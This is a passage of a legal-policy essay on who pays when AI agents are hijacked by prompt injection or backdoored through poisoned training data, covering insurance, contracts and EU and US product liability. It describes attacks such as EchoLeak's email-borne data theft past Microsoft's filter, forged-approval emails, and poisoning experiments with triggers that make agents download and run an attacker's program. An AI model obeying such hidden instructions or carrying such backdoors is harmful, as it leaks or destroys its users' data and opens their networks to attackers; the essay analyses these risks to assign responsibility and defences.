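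Companies that sell agents also need insurance against lawsuits. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, repeats Erin Kenneally's 2025 question about whether a network security liability policy would pay if customers sued because the insured company's own agents had broken into a system or destroyed data. Such policies exist mainly for companies whose defences fail, rather than for those whose software carries out the attack.

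Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance policies written specifically for AI. Claims Journal lists underperforming models, false outputs and intellectual property infringement among the risks they cover. The policies mostly protect against a model that does its job badly, so a business worried about hijacking would have to check whether a policy also covers a model that follows an attacker's instructions.

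Shared models create a deeper problem for insurers. If all 10,000 businesses in the example add the approval step, they will suffer an average of 20 hijackings a year, with total losses of $40 million. If the hijackings are independent, there will be between 11 and 29 in nearly every year, which an insurer can plan for. But suppose they all come from one flaw in the shared model, which attackers exploit at every business simultaneously, on average once in 500 years. The average annual loss is still $40 million, but the businesses lose $20 billion all at once. An executive at the broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error, according to Salangsang. Some insurers therefore exclude such events, which leaves deployers uninsured against the kind of failure they can do least about.

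### What the deployer cannot fix

Large customers have begun to object. At the Reuters NEXT conference in New York, the chief executive of Kraft Heinz argued that model developers should bear more responsibility for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) reports. The head of UPS stressed that companies must also protect the data they collect. Google's representative compared developers to computer makers, whom nobody blames for crimes that people commit with their machines. That comparison applies to criminals who use a model to attack someone, but not to customers whose own agents follow a criminal's instructions.

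A deployer can restrict an agent but can't examine or repair the model. OpenAI's contract forbids customers to reverse engineer any part of the service. It lets them ask once a year for an independent audit report on the company's security controls, but that report need not include how often the model follows hidden instructions. OpenAI can also update the service after the customer has tested its agent. The contract lets the customer terminate if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but not if the update merely makes the model more likely to follow hidden instructions.

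A deployer that reports a flaw also cannot count on the vendor to fix it. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established way to report flaws. A vendor that regards a weakness as inherent in its product has little reason to treat it as a bug.

The cap makes this worse by weakening the developer's incentive to prevent hijackings. Suppose the developer could halve the 20 remaining hijackings with extra training that costs $10 million a year. Its customers would save $20 million, so the training is worth doing. But the developer would face only ten fewer claims at $50,000 each, saving it $500,000 at most. Competition might lead it to do the training anyway, if customers could tell which model was safer. An individual business would have trouble telling, because it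 would expect one hijacking in 1,000 years instead of one in 500.

Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes him as saying that accountability will depend on what the companies knew and what guardrails they had. The comparison fits the break-ins of 2026 because the developers were running the agents themselves. In ordinary use, it supports holding the deployer responsible, because the law holds a tiger's keeper responsible and the deployer is the keeper of an office agent.

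Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks developers too often ask governments and the security industry to deal with the consequences of their products. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026), he asks developers to propose a realistic framework of legal accountability for what agents do. Developers' contracts already contain such a framework, but it applies only to customers, and it protects the developers who wrote it.

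A fairer contract would divide the loss according to what each company could control. In the PocketOS case, the deployer made a mistake by leaving a powerful token where the agent could read it. But it had not given the agent the token for this task, and it could not train the model to leave such tokens alone. Either company could have prevented the deletion, yet under a liability cap like OpenAI's, the deployer would pay for nearly all of the loss.

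## Is an agent that obeys hidden instructions a defective product?

A person whose files an AI agent deletes never agreed to a liability cap. In Europe, they can claim under product liability law without proving carelessness if the agent was defective. No developer knows how to build a model that never mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction, but people usually think of a defect as something the manufacturer could have avoided, such as a cracked axle. Whether such a weakness can be a defect depends partly on how serious it is and on what anyone could have done about it.

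### How often attacks succeed

Simple attacks worked on early agents. Syed and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 followed hidden instructions about a quarter of the time. Developers have since trained their models to resist such instructions, and some publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks.

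How often hidden instructions succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, all 200 attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

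Newer models resist these attacks better. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the June system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeed 0.41% of the time against that model, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even the lower rate is a problem, because email costs almost nothing to send. If 0.41% of assistants obeyed a malicious message, someone who sent it to 100,000 of them would hijack about 410.

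A low score also covers only the attacks the testers thought of. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 runs succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then set up a website so that the agent's routine troubleshooting led it to run his code, without ever telling it to do anything harmful. This worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. No successes in 720 independent runs would normally suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the test.

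Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built a harder test. They made working copies of more than fifty services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and used an automated attacker to develop attacks for 3,876 tasks. A program checked whether the harm had really happened, for instance whether money had moved. Claude Code was the most resistant agent, but attacks on it still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Against agents built with Google's development kit, 55.7% of attacks by outsiders succeeded. Some of these attackers could tamper with the agent's tools as well as the content it read, which most people sending an email could not do. But email, chat and calendars were among the places where agents were easiest to fool.

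The newest models are also vulnerable. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in the result, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, such as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Why the weakness may be permanent

Most defences treat prompt injection as an instruction hidden in data and try to keep the two apart. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that this misses the harder cases. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether the head really approved the refund. If the agent believes every such statement, it will pay fraudsters, but it can't ignore them all without refusing genuine claims.

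The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker has forged it without contradicting anything the agent can check. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, p, in both, so it carries out a fraction p of the forged requests and blocks a fraction 1 − p of the genuine ones. If it carries out only 10% of the forged requests, it blocks 90% of the genuine ones. Better training can't improve this trade-off, because the agent lacks the information needed to tell the cases apart.

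Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that such indistinguishable pairs will always exist. An agent that can check a digital signature, look up the approval in the company's records or ask its owner will face fewer of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but that is a prediction about how people will use agents.

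Their experiments suggest that the problem is already practical. They had one model write emails to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorised it only to read messages. The ordinary versions of these emails made the assistant send something in 0.67% of cases, compared with 96.7% after the attacking model had rewritten them in response to the assistant's behaviour. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. Without further changes, the rewritten emails also fooled GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. However, the attacker could read the assistant's instructions, which a real attacker often can't, and developers have since released stronger models.

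Two of Meta's filters for detecting injections did little better than chance at spotting emails that claimed false authority. When the user had permitted only reading, an open model that researchers had specially trained to resist injection replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the model it came from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a milder case. Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, yet it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation "somewhat more readily" than Claude Opus 5.

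This research helps developers in court less than its title suggests. It shows that an agent acting alone on claims it can't check will make mistakes, but developers decide how much the agent can check and have some say in what it can do alone.

### What limits on an agent achieve and cost

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested a simple rule that messages to outsiders needed approval. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked an assistant to do something its owner had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and something the owner had not, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised message in 6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the owner added the rule, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models sent no unauthorised messages. All three still did the authorised work.

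Nobody was attacking the assistants in this experiment, and the limit was a sentence that worked only if the model obeyed it. A restriction in the surrounding software is stronger because it applies even when the model is fooled. Chen and colleagues concluded that strong protection needs controls of this kind. They found that some agents refused a harmful action only after carrying it out.

A stricter design prevents the model that reads untrusted text from taking actions. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues had a separate model plan the whole task from the user's request alone, and ordinary software checked where each piece of data was going. The system completed 77% of the tasks on a standard benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That is a small loss for an assistant with access to someone's whole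 mailbox. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that such isolation also stops an agent from acting on a genuine approval in an email, so the loss could be larger in an office where approvals arrive that way.

Approval requests cost less to build, but people who receive too many start approving them without reading, which Syed and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Developers have a commercial reason to ask less often. Heaton reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic safety check the default in Claude Code, in place of questions to the user.

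### EchoLeak

The best-known case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could extract a business's internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its user's email and documents. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, which the employee didn't have to click on. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email along with genuine documents, follow the email's instructions and send internal data to the attacker through a link that loaded automatically. Microsoft had a filter for such emails, but the researchers worded theirs to get past it.

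Microsoft rated the flaw critical, repaired it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. It did not have to solve prompt injection to do this, because the attack needed several steps and blocking any one of them, such as the automatic loading of the link, would have stopped it. A lawyer for an injured customer could therefore describe the defect either as a model that obeys strangers or as an assistant with an unguarded route for data to leave. The manufacturer would find the second defect much harder to defend.

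### The European test for a defect

European Union member states must have laws implementing the Product Liability Directive in force by 9 December 2026. Governments often miss such deadlines, as most did with NIS2. A delay would hurt claimants, because a directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. A claimant in a country that missed the deadline would have to persuade a judge to interpret the old national law in line with the Directive, or sue the government for the delay.

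An assistant that reached the market before that date remains under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software or data. The new rules could apply to it if its manufacturer substantially modifies it. Switching to a new model might count as a substantial modification if it changes the assistant's performance and increases its risks in ways not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

Under the recitals, or explanatory passages, of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. The directive therefore covers the browser-based email agent that largely escapes the Cyber Resilience Act. It also covers the model inside the agent, as a component, if the agent's seller built it in. Free open-source software is exempt when its makers supply it outside commercial activity,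 but a company that puts such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

Courts judge a product by the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the victim personally expected. They must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use, the effect of other products connected to it and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". According to the recitals, a security vulnerability can make a product defective, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

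The recitals also state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A documented warning about hidden instructions may defeat a customer's contract claim, but won't by itself defeat a claim under the Directive.

None of this settles what the public may expect when nobody can remove a risk. The best precedent for claimants is *A v National Blood Authority*, which the English High Court decided in 2001 under the 1985 directive. More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period when these transfusions took place, no test could identify which bags did. The judge held that the infected blood was still defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and he refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the risk.

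Judges in two later English cases about artificial hips were more sympathetic to manufacturers and thought that avoidability could be relevant. Germany's highest civil court took a middle position in a 2009 case about a car's side airbags. It held that a manufacturer that can't design a danger away must weigh it against the product's benefits and consider whether the product should be sold at all. Under the German approach, the outcome for an email assistant would depend on what the assistant could do, because one that only drafts replies has most of the benefits and few of the dangers.

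### Proof and defences

A victim of prompt injection rarely knows what happened inside the assistant. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs and results of internal attack tests. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

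Another presumption matters more for AI. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that the defect or effect is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning can be a source of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works internally. A claimant could show that the harmful email contained hidden text, that the assistant did what the text requested, and that the manufacturer had found similar failures in its own tests. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the user had asked the assistant to send the files.

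Recital 30 may also make one successful claim useful to other claimants. It allows a court to find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The EU's top court established this in 2015, in a case about pacemakers. Customers of an assistant often use exactly the same model and software, so their assistants could be treated like pacemakers from one batch.

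The state-of-knowledge defence, also called the development risk defence, protects a manufacturer only if the most advanced knowledge available was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. It doesn't matter whether anyone could have repaired it. Researchers have described prompt injection publicly since 2022, so a manufacturer can't plausibly argue that the weakness was undiscoverable.

A manufacturer could try to define the defect more narrowly. Microsoft, for example, might have argued that everyone knew about prompt injection but nobody knew about the particular route in EchoLeak. The judge in the blood case rejected a similar argument, because once the risk was known, it made no difference that doctors couldn't tell which bags were infected. A court could still accept the defence for a truly new type of attack, at least until researchers publish it. Member states may remove the defence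 for particular kinds of product.

A manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The European Union gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example. This is much stricter than the English taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer implies. However, the victim's own negligence can reduce the compensation. The standard example is failing to install a security update, and manufacturers will probably argue that switching off every approval request is negligent too.

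A developer whose model is built into another company's product can also escape liability by proving that the defect comes from the design of the whole product. For example, if the seller of an email agent let it delete files without confirmation, the model's developer could blame that decision. The seller cannot escape liability by blaming the model, because it is also liable for defective components that it chose to build in.

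### One email and four losses

Suppose the owner of a small furniture company uses one AI assistant for her private and business email. A stranger sends her a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys them. It might send out her family photographs, her company's customer records or its unpublished designs, or delete her personal files. Assume she and her company could prove the defect in every case.

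| What the assistant does | Loss | What counts under the Directive | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sends out family photographs | €500 for distress | Nothing, unless the leak causes a medically recognised psychological injury | GDPR compensation |
| (b) Sends out customer records | €40,000 in response costs and lost customers | Nothing | The company's contract with the seller, up to any cap; GDPR claims by the customers |
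| (c) Sends out trade secrets | €300,000 in lost sales | Nothing | The same contract; a trade secrets claim against whoever uses the designs |
| (d) Deletes personal files | €1,500 to recover them | €1,500 | Contract or negligence |

Only the deletion clearly counts as damage eligible for compensation, so the owner could recover €1,500 of a possible €342,000. The European Union limited compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, and a leak leaves the data intact. Under the recitals, privacy violations and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The company's claim also fails because only natural persons can seek compensation.

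She might not recover even the full €1,500. If she could restore everything from a free backup, she would have no material loss. Any files that she also used for business would not count, because the Directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. By contrast, if the attack ruined a laptop that she used for both work and family, she could claim for it, because the Directive excludes physical property only if it is used *exclusively* for work. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

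The owner could claim for psychological injury only if the leak of the photographs caused a condition that a doctor certifies and that affects her general health. Ordinary embarrassment or worry isn't enough. If she developed such a condition, the Directive would cover her treatment and lost earnings, and also her suffering where national law allows compensation for it.

The Directive mostly excludes losses from data theft, yet Chen and colleagues found agents especially vulnerable to attacks that steal data. EchoLeak exposed business data without destroying any, so even a clear finding that Copilot was defective would have brought no compensation under the new rules. A manufacturer that considered only this law would put more effort into preventing deletions than leaks.

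### The American test

American product liability is mainly state law, and courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. The judges worried about making publishers strictly liable for ideas.

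Judges have since begun to separate a program's design from its content. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the mother of a boy who had died by suicide to bring product liability claims against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, but only over the app's design and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. A claim about prompt injection should count as a design claim, since the complaint is that the agent could send files on a stranger's instructions. The seller of an online agent may still argue that it provides a service rather than a product. The AI LEAD Act would end that argument by classifying AI systems as products.

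In many states, the claimant must then show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Because reducing the risk is enough, victims of prompt injection don't have to show that anyone could have eliminated the weakness. They need to show that a different design would have made the harm less likely or less serious at an acceptable cost.

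The obvious safer design is to give the agent narrower permissions. An email agent could ask before sending files to an address its user has never written to, and keep deleted files for thirty days. Ordinary software commonly has both features, so a developer could hardly call them impractical. The design by Debenedetti and colleagues is more ambitious, but a claimant could point to a working system with a measured performance loss of seven percentage points.

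The developer will probably argue that an agent that needs approval to act would be a different product. A buyer of a convertible can't complain that it lacks a steel roof, and someone who wants an agent to deal with email overnight doesn't want one that waits until morning for approval. This argument is fair against requiring approval for every message, but weak against requiring it for a few unusual or irreversible actions.

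The developer may also argue that a safer design was available and the customer didn't choose it. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A school bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm, and a bus later backed into one of its drivers. The court explained that a product sold without an optional safety feature is not defective if the buyer knows the product well and knows the feature is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risks. A bank with its own security team might meet those conditions, but a florist who accepts the default settings probably wouldn't. A developer that makes broad permissions the default also has less reason to blame the customer.

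California is more favourable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help claimants considerably in AI cases, because the developer holds the test results.

A comment in the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, however, protects "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as the early rabies vaccine, which saved lives but had serious side effects that no one could prevent. A manufacturer that makes such a product properly and gives adequate warnings is not strictly liable. Courts apply the comment mainly to drugs and medical devices, which have little in common with an email agent, and the comparison covers only the part of the risk that is unavoidable. Still, warnings protect a developer much more in America than under the European Directive.

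In federal court, a claimant generally can't use the later repair of a flaw like EchoLeak to prove that the product was defective, because the rule-makers didn't want to discourage repairs. The claimant can use the repair to show that a safer design was feasible, if the manufacturer disputes that. Similarly, under the European Directive, an update does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

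American law offers no better recovery for the four losses than European law does. The economic loss rule would usually bar a product liability claim for the customer records and the trade secrets, and a claim for the photographs would probably require a physical or serious emotional injury. The deleted files might count as damaged property, but only in a court that treats data as property.

### A deceived assistant and a deceived employee

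The developer's best argument is that people fall for forged approvals too. Criminals regularly persuade experienced accountants to pay false invoices, and this doesn't prove that the accountants are incompetent. If an agent resists deception about as well as a competent employee, the public is hardly entitled to expect more. Otherwise, every agent that reads outside text would be defective from the day it went on sale, and its manufacturer would in effect insure its users against every fraudster.

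Claimants can reply that the comparison with employees covers only some attacks. No accountant would email the whole client list to a stranger because of a sentence in white text on a white background. A message that works on one copy of a model will also often work on the others, whereas employees make mistakes individually. In most of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, emails written to attack one company's model also worked on its competitors' models. The manufacturer can spread the cost of these failures across its prices, which a person whose files were deleted can't do.

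Courts could accept both arguments for different attacks. When an agent obeys text that no attentive person would have followed, the claimant should normally be able to prove a defect, even if no model resists such text perfectly. A forged approval that would have deceived a careful employee is a harder case, and the court should then consider what the agent could do without a check. A well-run business doesn't let one employee send out its customer database based on an email alone. A manufacturer that lets its agent do so by default can't rely on the impossibility argument, because it could have required a second approval even if it couldn't make the model harder to fool.

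## Who answers for poisoned training data?

After a prompt injection, an investigator can usually find the email that contained the hidden instruction. Data poisoning is harder to trace because the cause may be a few pages among billions, possibly written before the model existed.

Suppose that in 2027 someone comments on thousands of blogs that a certain command is the standard fix for a certain kind of server. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the comments. A research group filters the crawler's archive into a training dataset and offers it on a hosting site. A developer trains a model on the dataset in 2028, and a software company fine-tunes the model for accountants in 2029. In 2030 an accounting firm's agent runs the command, which lets an attacker into the firm's network.

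Everyone in this chain has an excuse. The bloggers didn't write the comments, the crawler's operator copies everything it can, and the research group gave its dataset away. The developer used much the same public data as its competitors, the fine-tuner never saw that data, and the accounting firm bought a product that had passed its tests. Several of them could have reduced the risk, so their responsibilities overlap rather than leaving a true gap. But only the developer could examine both the data and the finished model.

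### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. They then gave each model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, meaning how unpredictable the text was. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

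The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of the training data was:

- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the model with 600 million parameters, or one token in about 29,000
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the model with 13 billion parameters, or one token in about 619,000

The experiment did not test whether a real attacker could get the poisoned text into the dataset, or whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic considers getting the text into the dataset the attacker's main difficulty. It also thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

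Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for the first step. They looked for comment sections on about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and simulated what would happen to poisoned comments there. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates give about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, a task that software can do. But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the earlier experiment, so 250 of them might not be enough.

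In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the second step with a much more dangerous backdoor. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated that a certain trigger called for a command that would download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the prompts containing such a path. It did about as well as a clean model on ordinary tests.

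That took roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to post on nearly 400 million pages to get 500,000 comments into the data. So the 250-document figure does not mean that anyone with a few blogs can take over a commercial agent.

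Researchers also disagree about how model size affects these attacks. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor became stronger with size, from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, and later training removed more of it from larger models. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, later training cut the effect from 19 percentage points to less than 3. Both results may be right, because the two attacks are so different. Neither team tested a model close to the size of a commercial one.

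Attackers can also poison the smaller datasets that companies use for fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that seemed to mention or favour the country, but models trained on the rest still came to favour it. They tried eleven defences on the data, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none reliably stopped the attack. However, the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, and most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. A company is therefore more likely to face this attack from a supplier it hired than from a stranger, and it can sue a supplier for breach of contract.

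### Finding a backdoor

If a good test for backdoors existed, a court could ask why the developer hadn't used it. Microsoft has a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

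The scanner relies on models repeating some of the poisoned data they have memorised, which they don't always do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Researchers had it generate 512 passages without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor.

Another method examines the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but tested only two small models. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the finished model sometimes revealed their attack, though less often when the attack had a trigger.

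A reasonable developer should probably run scans like these, because they cost little compared with training. But a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe, and a developer that relied on it alone would be ignoring published research. Hu and colleagues recommend also checking an agent's commands before they run, which would work whatever the trigger. The deployer often has to arrange that check.

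### Cases outside the laboratory

There is much less public evidence of real attacks. The best-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. In 2016 internet users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Gaperon-8B, a publicly available language model, has a backdoor from its original training, but its makers put it there for research. A Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the model's internal signals still looked English after the trigger, so a defence that searches those signals for French would miss it.

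OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database from April, describes a covert trade in planting false data in Chinese models. It is poor evidence for a court because it identifies neither a poisoned model nor a perpetrator.

Many supposed cases of poisoning may have nothing to do with training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who wrote on his own website that he was the best in his profession at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated this within 24 hours, which is far too fast for training, so they must have found the page by searching the web. It is less clear how chatbots picked up bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented. Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American's *This researcher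 made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* report that chatbots told users it was real.

If a chatbot found a false claim by searching, the company can block the page the same day, but if the model learned the claim in training, the company may have to retrain it. None of these cases involves a backdoor planted by an outsider in a leading commercial model, but a successful one might go unnoticed for years.

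### Who must prevent and report it

The AI Act's security duties help little with poisoned training data. Article 15 does not apply yet and, as Nolte and colleagues point out, covers only high-risk systems. Article 55 mainly requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to keep intruders out, but an attacker can poison training data by posting comments on blogs, without entering the developer's network.

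Other developers of general-purpose models in the EU have no specific duty to check their data for poison. They must publish a summary of their training data. For text from the web, the European Commission's template asks them to list the most heavily used 10% of domains. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Poison could therefore come from thousands of little-known blogs that the summary doesn't list. Most developers must also document where their data came from and how they selected it, but they only have to give that document to regulators who request it, not to victims. Those who fine-tune a model usually take on these duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which few do.

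Those further up the chain have hardly any duties. Crawler operators, research groups that publish free datasets and bloggers don't have to look for poison. Graf and colleagues suggest that website owners could require people to log in before commenting, and that developers could strip comments out of pages before training. Stripping comments looks like a small burden because only 3.4% of the sampled pages had them, though some of the lost text would be valuable, such as answers on technical forums. An American court that weighs this burden against the expected harm might one day find a developer careless for leaving comments in.

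Reporting duties have gaps for the same reason. A developer may have to report a poisoned model once it causes a serious incident, but a research group that finds poisoned data in its free dataset has no clear duty to warn the companies that downloaded it.

### Can a victim prove that the data caused the harm?

Under the Product Liability Directive, an individual whose files an agent deletes has to prove that the agent was defective, but not how it became defective. An agent that runs a stranger's program whenever it sees a certain file path is plainly defective. The manufacturer can't easily argue that the defect appeared later, because the backdoor was in the model when it went on sale.

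The manufacturer's best argument is the state-of-knowledge defence, because no available test may have been able to detect the backdoor. The defence is more plausible here than for prompt injection, where anyone can demonstrate the weakness, but the judge in the English blood case rejected it in a very similar situation. It also gets harder to use over time, because it takes into account knowledge that becomes available while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A company that runs its model online therefore has to keep up with new scanners. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, which should be long enough for most backdoors to be discovered.

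The data matter much more when the claimant is a company or the case is about negligence. The accounting firm would have to show that the developer overlooked something a careful developer would have caught, and that this led to the break-in. The most direct proof is a comparison with a matching model trained on clean data. Hu and colleagues made this comparison, and their clean models never produced the attacker's command when given the same triggers. No claimant could afford to repeat this with a commercial model, and a court would hesitate to order a developer to spend millions of dollars on it.

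A fixed command is easier to trace because it contains the address of the attacker's server, and a model is very unlikely to produce an obscure address it never encountered. If the address appears in the training data and not in anything the agent read that day, a judge could reasonably infer that it came from the training data. An expert would have much more trouble tracing the attack by Draganov and colleagues, in which no single answer mentions the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of the poison, and it sorted samples into five categories with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

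*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) probably wouldn't help a claimant who can't tell which of several datasets carried the poison. In that case, California's Supreme Court let women sue the makers of a pregnancy drug that their mothers had taken decades earlier, even though the women couldn't identify which company's pills had harmed them. The court divided liability by market share. But every maker had sold the same harmful drug, whereas most of the datasets would be harmless.

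### Is a dataset a component?

The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the final product. A component can be any item integrated into a product, "tangible or intangible", including a raw material. A claimant could argue that training data are the raw material of a model.

The argument has two weaknesses. Under the recitals, information such as the content of e-books and media files is not a product, and a dataset of web pages looks much like that. Also, a trained model doesn't contain its training documents the way a car contains its brakes. The EU's top court would have to settle the question, and until then a claimant would be unwise to sue only the dataset's maker.

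The model inside an agent is clearly a component, but a volunteer group that released it for free would normally be exempt. That leaves the agent's seller liable. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption, because it is arguably acting commercially. Its licence may also matter, because the exemption covers only software that people can freely use, modify and share, and some "open" models restrict use.

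Someone in the supply chain will usually be liable to individuals for harm the Directive covers. The company that sold the agent can try to recover any compensation it pays from its suppliers, but it has no claim against anyone who gave the data away for free and made no promises about it.

### Is it a crime to post poisoned text?

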